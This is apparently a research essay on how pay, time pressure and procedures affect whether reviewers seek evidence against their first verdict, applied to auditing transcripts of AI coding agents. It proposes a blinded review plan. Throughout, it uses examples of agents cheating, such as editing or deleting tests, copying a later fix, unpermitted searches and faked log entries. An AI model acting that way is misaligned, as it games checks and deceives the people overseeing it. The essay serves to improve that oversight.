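Every group opened more evidence against the forecast than for it, as one would expect from people with a duty to doubt. Without a remedy, auditors opened the same mix of evidence whatever the firm's concern, but their verdicts moved towards the one the firm seemed to want. On a scale from 1 to 11, they rated the forecast's reasonableness at 5.3 when the firm worried about costly investigations and 4.2 when it worried about uncritical acceptance.

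When the task had reminded auditors of their interest in the work, their verdicts did not show this difference. Zhou had expected this interest to weaken the firm's influence on their search, but they went against what the firm seemed to want. They opened more evidence against the client when the firm wanted efficiency, and more evidence for the client when the firm wanted scepticism. Interest in the work may therefore protect auditors from pressure, but it does not always lead them to evidence against the client.

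These results are fragile. Each group had 20 to 27 auditors, and the effect on search barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. Zhou excluded nine auditors who had misdescribed the firm's concern, and the effect on verdicts is not significant when they are included. Auditors in every group opened about seven items on average, so interest changed which items they opened but not how many. *How Does Intrinsic Motivation Improve Auditor Judgment in Complex Audit Tasks?* (Kadous and Zhou, 2019) used the same ranking task, and Zhou reports that the task led auditors to process information more broadly and deeply.

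Having to write the memo did not make auditors search more fairly. If anything, they favoured evidence for what the firm wanted, though the difference from auditors without a remedy could be due to chance. This is surprising because all the auditors had just read that the standards require them to consider evidence on both sides. The students who wrote down reasons had to justify each item as they chose it, whereas the auditors expected to justify the whole process at the end. Writing a memo at the end may lead auditors to defend their verdict. Hart and colleagues classed people who expected to justify their view to an audience as highly committed to it.

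Zhou compared auditors by what their firm wanted, not by their own preliminary assessments. The experiment therefore shows how auditors respond to someone else's preference, but not whether they looked for evidence supporting their own first verdict.

### When a mistake would be serious

Earlier research suggested that auditors who have to reconsider a published opinion would look for evidence that they had been right. Notre Dame Business, the magazine of Ricchiute's school, reports that the investigators in his restatement cases instead looked for the worst case against their own firm, especially when the stakes were very high.

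To explain this, Ricchiute gave one group of audit partners and managers summaries of the evidence and another group the contracts, invoices and memoranda themselves. The first group looked for confirming evidence and the second for disconfirming evidence. Because the experiment varied the form of the evidence and not the stakes, it can explain why laboratory studies that use summaries disagree with practice, but it doesn't show that high stakes make people look for contrary evidence. If the same holds for AI audits, a reviewer who reads a language model's summary of a run may look for more confirming evidence than one who reads the transcript.

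The firm's auditors may also have been protecting the firm. The company's board sends its own team to examine the same evidence, and that team may find whatever the auditors overlook. Like the debater, the auditors benefit from knowing the strongest evidence against their opinion, even if they hope to keep that opinion.

Higher stakes can also lead people to contrary evidence by making it useful in ordinary life. Hart and colleagues include an experiment in which people chose someone to go on a date with. Those who expected the date to happen, and so had good reason to learn the person's faults, preferred information that counted against their choice (−0.44 and −0.53 in two versions of the task). When the date was only hypothetical, the figures were −0.25 and 0.28.

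High stakes can change a reviewer's verdict without changing which evidence the reviewer looks for. *The Effects of Exposure to Practice Risk on Tax Professionals' Judgements* found that tax professionals recommended an aggressive position more strongly for a low-risk client, and processed information about identical transactions differently depending on the client's risk.

| | How much people inspect | Which side they inspect |
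| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay for a correct verdict | Often more | More support for the first verdict, in small student experiments |
| Having to justify oneself | More for a sceptical or unknown reviewer than for a trusting one; no change in Zhou's experiment | Often what the reviewer or firm seems to want; slightly more contrary evidence when students justified each choice |
| Stakes | Little direct evidence | No consistent effect; contrary evidence when it is useful to know the worst |
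| Interest in the task | No change in the number of items | Less of what the firm seemed to want, in one experiment |

### Paid by the developer or paid per defect

None of these experiments tested auditors of AI systems, so we can only infer how payment would affect them. Suppose a detector flags an agent for an online search. Two auditors read only the flagged message and conclude that the agent cheated. One works for the agent's developer, which will decide whether to hire her again. The other earns $500 for each violation she confirms.

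The developer's auditor has a strong reason to open the agent's instructions, because they could show that the agent was allowed to search. The other auditor could only lose $500 by looking. If both had started with an unflagged run that seemed clean, the auditor paid per violation would be the one to keep looking. Each auditor looks for contrary evidence when she would profit if her first verdict were wrong, so looking for such evidence doesn't by itself show that she wants to be right.

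Paying an auditor per defect should make her inspect more, but it also rewards her for looking for failures like the ones she already knows. At $500 per defect, she might earn $5,000 in a day by varying the phrase "not bad" and finding ten more failures, but only $500 by testing other subjects and finding one new kind of failure. Paying once for each kind of failure would reduce this problem, but she would still earn nothing for discovering that a suspected defect is harmless.

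A record of what the developer's auditor opened might not reveal pressure on her. In Zhou's study, auditors without a remedy changed their verdicts to suit the firm while opening the same mix of evidence. Disclosing who pays her may not improve her judgment, since Zhou cites research in which people who disclosed a conflict of interest became more biased than people who didn't.

A reviewer who knows that someone is under pressure may check that person's work more carefully. In *The effect of source credibility on tax professional judgment in consulting engagements*, tax professionals reviewed advice most thoroughly when their firm's national tax office had written it and the firm itself had started the engagement, which they saw as prone to bias. Someone reviewing the developer's auditor might likewise check more if she knew who was paying the auditor, but she would not necessarily open the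 evidence most likely to prove the auditor wrong.

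## What do time pressure and workload do to the choice?

An auditor who wants to be right may still face a deadline, a cap on how many items she may open, or a queue of other runs to review. Any of these could change how much she reads, what she reads first, or which side's evidence she reads. Reading less is a different problem from reading one-sidedly, since she could open two items instead of ten and still take one from each side.

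A deadline and a cap on the number of items can lead the same reviewer to different evidence. Suppose the reviewer of the sorting function needs two minutes to read the agent's summary and twenty to read its changes to the test files. If she may open only one item, she can choose the file changes, from which she would learn far more. If she has only ten minutes, she can finish only the summary. Her preference for supporting evidence has not changed, but the evidence most likely to prove her wrong takes too long to read. If she has a queue of runs to review, she can read the file changes, but she then has twenty fewer minutes for the other runs.

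### Half an hour or a whole hour

The most direct test of a deadline comes from software testing. *The effects of confirmation bias and time pressure in software testing* (Salman, 2019) reports an experiment with 42 students taking a master's course in Oulu, Finland. They used a written specification to design tests for an app that recommends musicians and plans trips to their concerts. People in a trial run had needed 45 minutes on average. Half the students had 30 minutes and heard three reminders of the time left, while the others had an hour and no reminders.

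Tests of behaviour described in the specification again counted as confirmatory, and all other tests as disconfirmatory. One student's disconfirmatory test checked whether the trip plan took account of changes in the user's location, which the specification didn't mention.

| | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid tests written by 21 students | 174 | 197 |
| Students who finished early | 0 | 6 |
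| Time pressure they felt, from 0 to 100 (median) | 83 | 55 |

Both groups of students wrote mainly confirmatory tests, and the deadline did not significantly change the proportion. The group with an hour wrote 21 more confirmatory tests than the other group but only two more disconfirmatory ones. Most of the students had almost no testing experience, so they may have run out of ideas before the time was up.

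The score that the researchers used could have hidden an effect, however. They had listed 18 possible confirmatory tests and 50 possible disconfirmatory ones, and they calculated

bias score = confirmatory tests written / 18 − disconfirmatory tests written / 50

People in a hurry tend to write fewer tests, so the bias score makes them look less biased than people with more time who choose the same mix. For example, a student who writes six confirmatory tests and two disconfirmatory ones scores 0.29, while a student who writes three and one scores 0.15, although three-quarters of the tests are confirmatory in both cases.

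*Confirmation bias and time pressure* reports a stronger bias under time pressure after pooling this experiment with three replications. If the replications used the same score, the finding is more convincing, because that score makes this effect harder to detect. But the results differed between sites, and the researchers found no feature of the sites that explained why.

Salman also reports interviews with 12 practitioners, which pointed to time pressure as a major cause of confirmatory testing. The first experiment may have found no such effect because the students only designed tests and never had to choose which to run. A tester with forty tests and time for ten will probably start with the functions that customers were promised. In another experiment, with 87 novice professionals, time pressure did not change how people perceived their own performance, so a reviewer may not notice if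 a deadline makes her search worse.

Time pressure can also affect how people interpret evidence. In an experiment by Ask and Granhag (2007), criminal investigators judged witness statements that either supported or contradicted the main hypothesis of a case. Those under high time pressure kept more closely to their first belief, and later evidence affected them less. This suggests that a hurried auditor could open the right file and still dismiss what it shows, although the experiment did not test how people choose which evidence to inspect.

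### What people look at first

*Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019), a review of earlier studies, describes an experiment by Mäntylä and Itkonen in which manual testers under time pressure achieved less overall but more for the time they spent. One would expect this if testers find the easy defects early and the hard ones late.

In Fehrenbacher and Smith's experiment, also in the review, people choosing software to buy concentrated on higher-level topics when they were short of time and looked more at details when they weren't. People searched best when they had a time limit and also had to write down the reasons for their choice. In an audit, the agent's plan and summary are the higher-level material and a deleted test is a detail, so a deadline could push a reviewer towards the agent's own account even if she has no wish to confirm it.

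Time pressure doesn't always make people stick to an earlier decision. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* covers another experiment, in which high time pressure made people less willing to continue a troubled software project.

In *The Games We Play*, Teoh and Hutcherson (2022) recorded what people looked at first under a time limit. In each round, a participant could accept a proposed division of money with a partner or take the default of $50 each. Two boxes hid the participant's and the partner's proposed amounts, and the participant could open either. In the *dictator game*, the partner had no say. In the *ultimatum game*, the partner could reject the participant's choice and leave both with nothing, so the partner's amount mattered even to a selfish participant.

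In the first experiment, 100 people had either three or ten seconds for each choice, and the shorter limit reduced the number of looks by almost a fifth. In the second, 204 people had either 1.5 or ten seconds, and the shorter limit reduced the number of looks by more than a third. The shorter limit also made people in the dictator game more likely to check their own amount first, and people in the ultimatum game more likely to check their partner's first. These effects on order were clear in the second experiment but weak in the first.

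Under the shorter time limit, people who looked at their partner's amount first were more likely to give up money for the partner's benefit. With ten seconds, this relation was weaker or absent. But Teoh and Hutcherson didn't control which amount people saw first, and some people may have looked at the partner's amount first because they already meant to be generous.

These games suggest that a time limit makes people follow the priorities of their task more closely, although no player had a first verdict to confirm and each round offered only two facts. Under a time limit, an auditor whose job is to clear honest runs quickly might start with the summary, while one who has to report any tampering might start with the test files.

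### When only a few items are allowed

There is clearer evidence that people favour supporting information when the number of items they can request is capped than when they face a deadline. *Selective exposure to information* (Fischer, Jonas and colleagues, 2005) reports four experiments on such limits. In the first, setting a maximum number of items increased people's preference for supporting information. In the second, a hint that information was scarce had the same effect, although people could still request as much as they liked.

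Fischer and colleagues used their last two experiments to look for the reason. They conclude that people search for the best information and tend to expect supporting information to be better. People rely more on this expectation when they can have only a few items.

A cap on how many files a reviewer opens can change the balance of supporting and conflicting evidence she sees, even if her thinking stays the same. In an invented example, a reviewer thinks a run is clean and ranks ten files by how good she expects each to be. Her ranking from best to worst is S, S, C, S, S, C, S, C, C, C, where S is a file that supports her verdict and C is one that conflicts with it.

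| Files she may open | Supporting | Conflicting | Supporting share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 100% |

The cap removes files only from the bottom of her ranking, where she had put most of the conflicting ones. If she had ranked the files by how different they would look if her verdict were wrong, the same cap would have kept the most informative ones. So a tight limit does the most harm to a reviewer who ranks evidence badly.

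*Limited Cognitive Ability and Selective Information Processing* (Leung, 2020) presents a mathematical model of a person who receives signals one after another and can process only some of them. She prefers strong signals, and if she already has a strong belief, she also shows confirmation bias in choosing which signals to process. The model suggests that limited capacity and a firm belief can be enough to produce the bias, but it doesn't show that real reviewers choose this way.

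Capping how many items people may choose is different from offering them fewer items. In *Selective exposure and information quantity*, Fischer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey found that people favour evidence supporting their view when offered ten items, but opposing evidence when offered two. They think this explains why experiments on selective exposure disagree. A reviewer who may open two files from a list of ten might therefore search differently from one whose list contains only two.

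### An emergency exercise

Emergencies often combine deadlines with scarce resources. Paulus, Fathi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Interplay of Data and Cognitive Bias in Crisis Information Management*, ran an exercise with 24 people, 21 of whom had experience of crisis work. Three teams each dealt with an epidemic in a fictional country. Each team's analysts had two and a half hours to prepare maps and tables, then an hour with decision-makers to decide where to put treatment centres.

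The researchers gave each analyst only part of the infection figures for the worst-hit district. In one country, that district had 310 cases over four months, but each analyst had figures for only one month, and one analyst's data showed just five cases. All three teams noticed that their members had different data. They could have merged the files, and one analyst suggested it, but each team ended up relying on one member's figures. Near the end, an analyst said it made no sense to start analysing data in the last 20 minutes.

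After the timed work, participants filled in a survey about the district they had given the most treatment centres to. It described ten new datasets, five suggesting that the district deserved priority and five suggesting that it didn't. The 17 people in the analysis selected an average of 2.94 supporting datasets and 1.82 opposing ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.011).

Paulus and colleagues connect this preference for supporting evidence with time pressure, but the exercise can't show that time pressure caused it. Everyone worked to the same deadlines, so we don't know what they would have selected without them. About 62% of their selections were supporting evidence, which looks typical compared with the Munich students' choices about health insurance but biased compared with the psychiatrists' requests. Neither comparison shows the effect of the deadlines, because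 the people, the subject and the material all differed.

The timed stages had also ended before participants made these selections. The survey told them they had limited time and resources to evaluate the datasets, but this was more like the hint of scarcity in Fischer's second experiment than a deadline. Participants also had to pick the datasets most important for further work. Someone who has just sent treatment centres to a district may need to know how many of its health workers are infected, whether or not she doubts her decision.

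The researchers could have tested the effect of time pressure by letting some teams, chosen at random, work without a deadline before giving everyone the same survey. This comparison would also help explain the unmerged files. In the last half-hour, the analysts paid little attention to repairing their data, possibly because of the deadline. But a team with a whole day might also stop questioning its data once it had a map to present.

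### A queue of long runs

People who evaluate AI agents often have much more material than they can read, even when no single case is urgent. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied *deep research agents*, AI systems that search for information over many steps and then write a report. To check an automated evaluator of these agents, two specialists in language processing each went through 20 runs in full. A run contained about 155 actions and 286 claims, so the 20 runs contained about 8,800 actions and claims in total. At 10 to 20 seconds for each, one pass took 25 to 50 person-hours.

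That is between one and a quarter and two and a half hours per run. At this rate, one person would need roughly 8,000 to 16,000 hours, or four to eight working years, to read the 6,390 transcripts from the AI Security Institute's hacking puzzles. (Those transcripts are of a different kind, so the figure only indicates the scale.)

As a system improves and its failures become rarer, a reviewer has to read more to find them. Zhan and colleagues report that the specialists found discrepancies in 71% of the units they reviewed in the first round. They used what they learned to improve the evaluator, and by the third round the figure was about 4%. Twenty units picked at random would have been enough to reveal the original problem, since about 14 of them would have had a discrepancy. At 4%, there is a 44% chance that twenty random units contain none.

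A reviewer with a long queue may be tempted to read a little of every run. This example uses the invented percentages from earlier, with cheating in a fifth of all runs and both kinds of mistake equally bad. The reviewer has 100 runs and 100 minutes, and she can read a run's summary in one minute and its file changes in ten.

| How she spends the 100 minutes | Runs she inspects | Wrong verdicts to expect, out of 100 |
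| --- | --- | --- |
| Clears every run unread | 0 | 20.0 |
| Reads every summary | 100 | 19.6 |
| Reads the file changes of ten random runs | 10 | 18.8 |

If she reads the summaries, she can truthfully report that she looked at every run, but she prevents only about a third as many mistakes as she would by reading ten sets of file changes. Neither plan prevents many. She would prevent more by reading the file changes of ten flagged runs, but she would learn nothing about the unflagged ones.

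A reviewer with fifty runs still to read also has more reason to avoid extra paperwork. In *Bias in the Loop*, having to type in a correction was enough to make people flag fewer wrong values.

Having too much information about one question may affect people differently. Paulus and colleagues cite a working paper, *Information Overload and Confirmation Bias*, as showing that overload causes confirmation bias. But a reviewer reading a short, clear transcript can still feel pressed because she has fifty more to review.

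She may also get tired and stop sooner on the fiftieth run than on the first. Comparing her early and late reviews wouldn't show that fatigue was the reason, because she will also have learned which files are worth opening. An experimenter could give reviewers the same transcripts in different orders and include some cheats that each show up in only one file. Late in the day, reviewers who have become more skilled would open fewer files but still open the one that reveals the cheat, while tired reviewers would skip it more often.

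### Reading less and reading one-sidedly

The evidence differs for each of these limits, and in the experiments described here, nobody varied the length of a queue.

| Limit | How much people inspect | What they inspect first | Which side they inspect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deadline on one case | Less in the money games; somewhat fewer tests in Oulu | What matters most for the task, in the money games | No clear change in Oulu; more confirmatory tests when researchers pooled four experiments |
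| Cap on the number of items | Less, by definition | Probably what they expect to be best | More support |
| Long queue | Complete reading soon becomes impossible | Not tested in these experiments | Not tested in these experiments |

A manager with an overloaded team needs to know whether her reviewers search fairly but stop too soon, or search one-sidedly. More time should help with the first problem but may do little for the second. The students in Oulu who had twice as long wrote hardly any more tests of what the specification left out.

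## Which procedures bring reviewers to evidence against their first verdict?

Giving reviewers more time or a bonus for being right doesn't reliably lead them to evidence against their first verdict. A procedure can act more directly on which evidence they inspect, for example by giving them a specific question to answer or by hiding someone else's verdict from them. Asking themselves how the opposite could be true is the remedy with the best direct support, and also the simplest. The longer technique that intelligence agencies teach has done badly in trials.

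### Considering the opposite

A reviewer who believes a run was clean can suppose that the agent cheated, and ask what evidence she would then expect to find and where. If she would expect a deleted test, for example, she knows which file to open.

In two experiments by Lord, Lepper and Preston (*Considering the opposite*, 1984), prompting people to consider the opposite possibility reduced bias more than asking them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. In one, people judged new evidence on a social issue. Those who imagined how they would have reacted if the evidence had pointed the other way were less inclined to dismiss what conflicted with their view. In the other, people tested an impression of someone's personality, and they searched less for support if the materials had already drawn their attention to the opposite impression.

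The personality experiment is especially relevant because it concerns what people look for. But materials that point out the opposite help people consider it, as the list of items about Alzheimer's disease helped the psychiatrists. A reviewer of a transcript has no such help and can still miss any kind of cheating that doesn't occur to her.

Less direct instructions may not help. In *Assessing impact of instruction treatments on positive test selection in hypothesis testing*, Carruth (2008) tried to remove the conditions that make positive tests efficient, using instructions about common events, the serious consequences of a miss and an alternative hypothesis. None of these instructions changed how often people chose positive tests. Participants had to work out for themselves what these facts implied for their choice of test, whereas someone who considers the opposite asks directly what she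 would see if she were wrong.

*Weakening the ideological immune system* (2023) compared considering the opposite with lessons about bias and with an appeal to social norms. The researchers submitted their plan for review before collecting data, and found evidence that the appeal to social norms reduced selective exposure. So reviewers may be more likely to look for contrary evidence when their colleagues expect it than when each reviewer decides alone.

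Considering the opposite can also reduce the influence of a verdict that came from another source. In an experiment by Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, a suggested figure influenced experts' estimates less if the experts first listed arguments against it. A reviewer who sees that a detector has flagged cheating with 9 out of 10 confidence could likewise list arguments against that verdict, although the experiment measured estimates and not what the experts chose to inspect.

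### Comparing rival explanations

Intelligence agencies teach a more elaborate procedure, the *analysis of competing hypotheses*, which Richards Heuer developed for American analysts. After the September 2001 attacks and the invasion of Iraq, a US law required structured techniques of this kind, although hardly anyone had tested them.

The analyst makes a table with the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. She rates how well each item fits each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent), and removes items that fit all the explanations about equally well. She then adds up only the negative ratings for each explanation and treats the one with the total closest to zero as the most likely. Finally, she checks how much her conclusion depends on her assumptions and lists future findings that would support or undermine it.

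The reviewer of the sorting function might fill in the table like this (the findings and ratings are invented):

| Evidence | Honest repair | Altered tests | Copied a later fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summary describes an honest repair | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Test files unedited | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Code nearly identical to a later fix | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total of negative ratings | −1 | −2 | 0 |

The table helps her choose what to open next. She can ignore the summary because it fits every explanation. Unedited test files fit both an honest repair and a copied one, so she needs the commands that would show whether the agent opened the project's later history to tell those two apart.

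The rule of counting only negative ratings is harder to defend. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, give an example with five items of evidence. Four strongly support hypothesis A and one strongly conflicts with it. For hypothesis B, one item is mildly supportive, one mildly conflicts and three are neutral. The rule ranks B higher because it ignores all the evidence supporting A. That would make sense if one conflicting item could refute a hypothesis, but it seldom can in intelligence work or in most audits.

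*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) describes how 50 British analysts decided which of four invented tribes a prisoner belonged to. They had 12 facts about him and figures for how common each fact was in each tribe. Half of the analysts, chosen at random, had a half-day of training in the analysis of competing hypotheses and then used it. The others worked in their own way.

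| | Trained (25) | Untrained (25) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Took account of how well each item separated the tribes | 20 | 8 |
| Checked whether different assumptions would change the conclusion | 15 | 1 |
| Took account of the tribes' sizes | 3 | 13 |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 | 8 (one gave no answer) |

The training made analysts more careful in some respects but no more likely to be right. Only five of the trained analysts followed the counting rule, so the rule can't explain most of their mistakes. Nine of the 25 reached a conclusion that didn't match their own table.

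Ignoring the tribes' sizes was a serious mistake in this task. The Conda made up 30% of the population and the Acanda 5%. Given all the information, the prisoner was most likely to be a Conda (46%) and least likely to be an Acanda (8%). An analyst who weighed the 12 facts perfectly but ignored the tribes' sizes would have put the Acanda first, because the facts fit the Acanda slightly better. A reviewer can make the same mistake if she finds something that looks like cheating and forgets how rarely agents cheat.

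Mandel and colleagues found that trained analysts were better at judging which facts were useful, even though their final probabilities were slightly less accurate than the untrained group's. But the untrained analysts' instructions were quite similar to the technique. They were asked to consider all the hypotheses, name the most diagnostic facts and explain why they rejected the alternatives, and 14 of them drew a table with the tribes as columns. The full technique may add little to that simpler advice, and the experiment can't show how much the simpler advice helps.

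The analysts had all the facts from the start, so only their lists of future findings indicate what they would have looked for. Eighteen trained analysts listed 68 findings, of which 22 would support their conclusion, 19 would count against it and 27 could do either. The mix is balanced, but it can't be compared with the untrained group's because the researchers didn't ask that group for a list.

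In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues (2021) gave 191 law students a criminal case with a main suspect and let each student choose six questions to ask from a list of 24. Half the listed questions sought incriminating information and half sought exonerating information. Some students had learned about the analysis of competing hypotheses, and the others had read general information about biases. Both groups preferred the exonerating questions, so there was no bias towards guilt for the technique to reduce. Either the warnings about bias worked equally well in both groups or law students look for exonerating evidence anyway. A third group with no warning would have helped to separate these explanations.

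For an audit, I would keep the list of rival explanations and the search for evidence that distinguishes between them, but drop the counting rule. Filling in a full table for every transcript would also take a lot of time, and the trials haven't shown that it helps.

### Hiding the verdict until later

A reviewer who considers the opposite is trying to resist a verdict she already knows. Forensic scientists have a procedure for delaying that knowledge. In *linear sequential unmasking*, which Itiel Dror and colleagues proposed in 2015, an examiner records the features of the crime-scene fingerprint before she sees the suspect's print. She may revise her notes afterwards, within limits, but the record shows what she changed and when. Details irrelevant to the comparison, such as a confession, stay hidden.

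The procedure responds to evidence that such details can change an expert's verdict. In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the expert had judged to match years earlier, but said the prints came from a notorious case of mistaken identification. Only one expert still called the pair a match. The experiment had only five participants, and it tested the effect of misleading information, not the procedure meant to prevent it. It also tested how experts interpret evidence rather than how they choose what to inspect, since both prints were in front of them.

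In a transcript review, the order in which evidence is revealed would also affect what the reviewer inspects. The software could open the agent's instructions and file changes first, then its commands, and show the agent's summary and the detector's flag only after the reviewer had entered a verdict. She would then have to look at the more informative files before reading the agent's own account. The instructions have to come early because they contain the rules. Hiding the flag also hides its message numbers, so she would need longer to find the suspicious passage.

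A recent audit of AI training data worked in a similar way. In *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had built 6,913 pairs of cases, each an original and an edited version. Suppose a person qualifies for a benefit only if she is both a resident and employed. An edit might remove the evidence that she is a resident. A label then records whether the residence condition still holds and whether the decision changes.

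To check the labels, three reviewers independently examined 400 randomly drawn pairs. They saw the rule and both versions of the case, but not the labels for the edited version, the AI models' judgments or one another's answers. They judged whether the condition still held before learning what the edit was meant to do. They then discussed and settled their disagreements before seeing the original labels.

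The reviewers found that 37 of the 400 labels for the edited condition were wrong, but only 15 of the labels for the final decision were. A mistake about residence, for example, doesn't change the decision if the person is unemployed and fails to qualify anyway. If the reviewers had seen the labels first, they might have accepted some of the 37 wrong ones. The audit can't show how many, because no second group reviewed the cases with the labels visible. The labels for the original cases were assumed to be correct, so the audit could not have found errors in them.

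Zhang and colleagues used the pairs to train a model to recognise evidence that could change a decision. In principle, a reviewer could use such a model to choose which items to check first. It classified 68% of the test items correctly, compared with the 59% that would have been correct if it had answered "no" every time. The researchers haven't tested whether it helps people review evidence, and a reviewer who relied on it would be letting another machine decide where to look.

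### What auditing standards require

Nolder and Kadous describe how the standards in force in 2018 required financial auditors to be sceptical in general and open to signs of fraud and management bias. Two revised international standards, ISA 540 (2018) on accounting estimates and ISA 315 (2019) on identifying risks, go further. They require auditors to design procedures that are not biased towards obtaining evidence that may corroborate or towards excluding evidence that may contradict.

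In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard AS 1105 defines audit evidence to include information that either supports or contradicts management's assertions. Contradictory information therefore counts as evidence once the auditor has it, but this definition alone does not cover how she looks for evidence, as the international rule does.

Neither rule specifies which document an auditor should open. A rule against biased procedures resembles the instruction to be fair and unbiased, which helped people less in the 1984 experiments than the instruction to consider the opposite. Zhou's auditors had read a similar rule just before their search, and having to write a memo didn't make that search more balanced.

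Auditors can weigh contradictory evidence only if they open the documents that contain it, and even then they may give it too little weight. Austin, Hammersley and Ricci (2020) address this tendency to underweight evidence in *Improving Auditors' Consideration of Evidence Contradicting Management's Estimate Assumptions*.

Nolder and Kadous argue that a way of thinking carries over from one task to the next until something changes it. If they are right, a reviewer who has spent the morning clearing flags may approach an afternoon of unflagged runs with the same mindset. A team could alternate the two kinds of work, or begin each session with a known case of cheating.

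### A second reader and a fixed list

A second reviewer is most useful when she doesn't know the first verdict. Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of the cheating runs she reads, and their misses are unrelated. Both will then miss only 9% of those runs. If the second reviewer knows the first verdict and accepts half of the runs marked "clean" without checking them, the two will miss nearly 20%.

Two reviewers who read only the agent's summary will miss the same cheats, even if the first verdict is hidden from the second reviewer. One could start with the file changes and the other with the commands. Choosing reviewers with different beliefs may also help. Dhami and colleagues describe a small experiment in which nine groups of three people used a shared version of analysis of competing hypotheses. All the groups showed confirmation bias, and it was stronger in groups whose members held similar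 beliefs.

There is good evidence for combining separate judgments of the same material. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, then averaged them across analysts, which reduced the average error by 61%. The training had produced no such improvement.

Reading every run twice is a poor way to find more cheats when reading time is limited. Suppose 20 of 100 runs contain cheating, reviewers have time for 100 readings, and each reading catches 70% of the cheats. Reading every run once should catch 14 cheats. Giving 50 runs two independent readings should catch about nine, because the other ten cheats are in runs that nobody opened. A second reading is better used on a random sample, where it shows how much the first reviewer misses.

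Teams can also decide which files to open before anyone reads a run. A first verdict can't bias a list written that early, though the list can still reflect what the team expects to find. None of the experiments above compared a fixed list with free choice. Reviewers may stop once they finish the list, as happened in the six attempts in the Python experiment that ended at the compulsory check. With a rigid list, METR's investigators also couldn't have added a search for faked log entries after finding some by accident. Reviewers therefore need time for checks that aren't on the list, and should record them separately.

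### A plan for one batch

Suppose a company has 1,000 coding runs in which the agent passed, and a detector has flagged 40 of them for cheating. Two reviewers could proceed as follows:

1. Before opening any run, they write down the ways in which an agent could have passed without doing the work, and name a file that would reveal each one. (2 person-hours)
2. A colleague mixes the 40 flagged runs with 60 random unflagged ones and hides the flags and the agents' summaries. (1 hour)
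3. For each run, the first reviewer opens the agent's instructions, file changes and commands, and records how likely she thinks it is that the agent cheated. (15 minutes a run, 25 hours)
4. She supposes that she is wrong, decides which other item would be most likely to show it, and opens that item. (5 minutes a run, about 8 hours)
5. The software shows her the summary and any flag. She may change her verdict, but the earlier one stays on record. (2 minutes a run, about 3 hours)
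6. The second reviewer goes through a random 25 of the runs in the same way, without knowing the first reviewer's verdicts and starting with the commands. The two then discuss their disagreements. (about 11 hours)

The whole plan takes about 51 person-hours. Reading the same three files for only the 40 flagged runs would take ten but leave out the unflagged runs.

| Part of the plan | Experiments in any field | Nearest example in AI work |
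| --- | --- | --- |
| Listing rival explanations | Mixed: analysts judged the usefulness of evidence better but were no more often right | Guides advise settling the aim first |
| Fixing the checks in advance | None described here | Compulsory check in the Python experiment, with no comparison group |
| Hiding flags and summaries | Indirect: misleading context changed fingerprint experts' verdicts | Hidden labels in the 400-pair audit, with no comparison group |
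| Considering the opposite | Yes, including one experiment on what people search for | None described here |
| Blind second reading | Indirect: averaging analysts' separate judgments reduced error | Three independent reviewers in the 400-pair audit |

None of these studies tested any part of the plan with professional AI auditors. A company could test whether hiding flags and summaries helps during ordinary work by adding some runs with known cheats to the batch and hiding the flags and summaries in a random half of all the runs. If hiding them helps, reviewers should catch more of the known cheats in that half without wrongly accusing more honest agents. The company could also tell from the item a reviewer chooses in the fourth step whether she looked for something that could prove her wrong.
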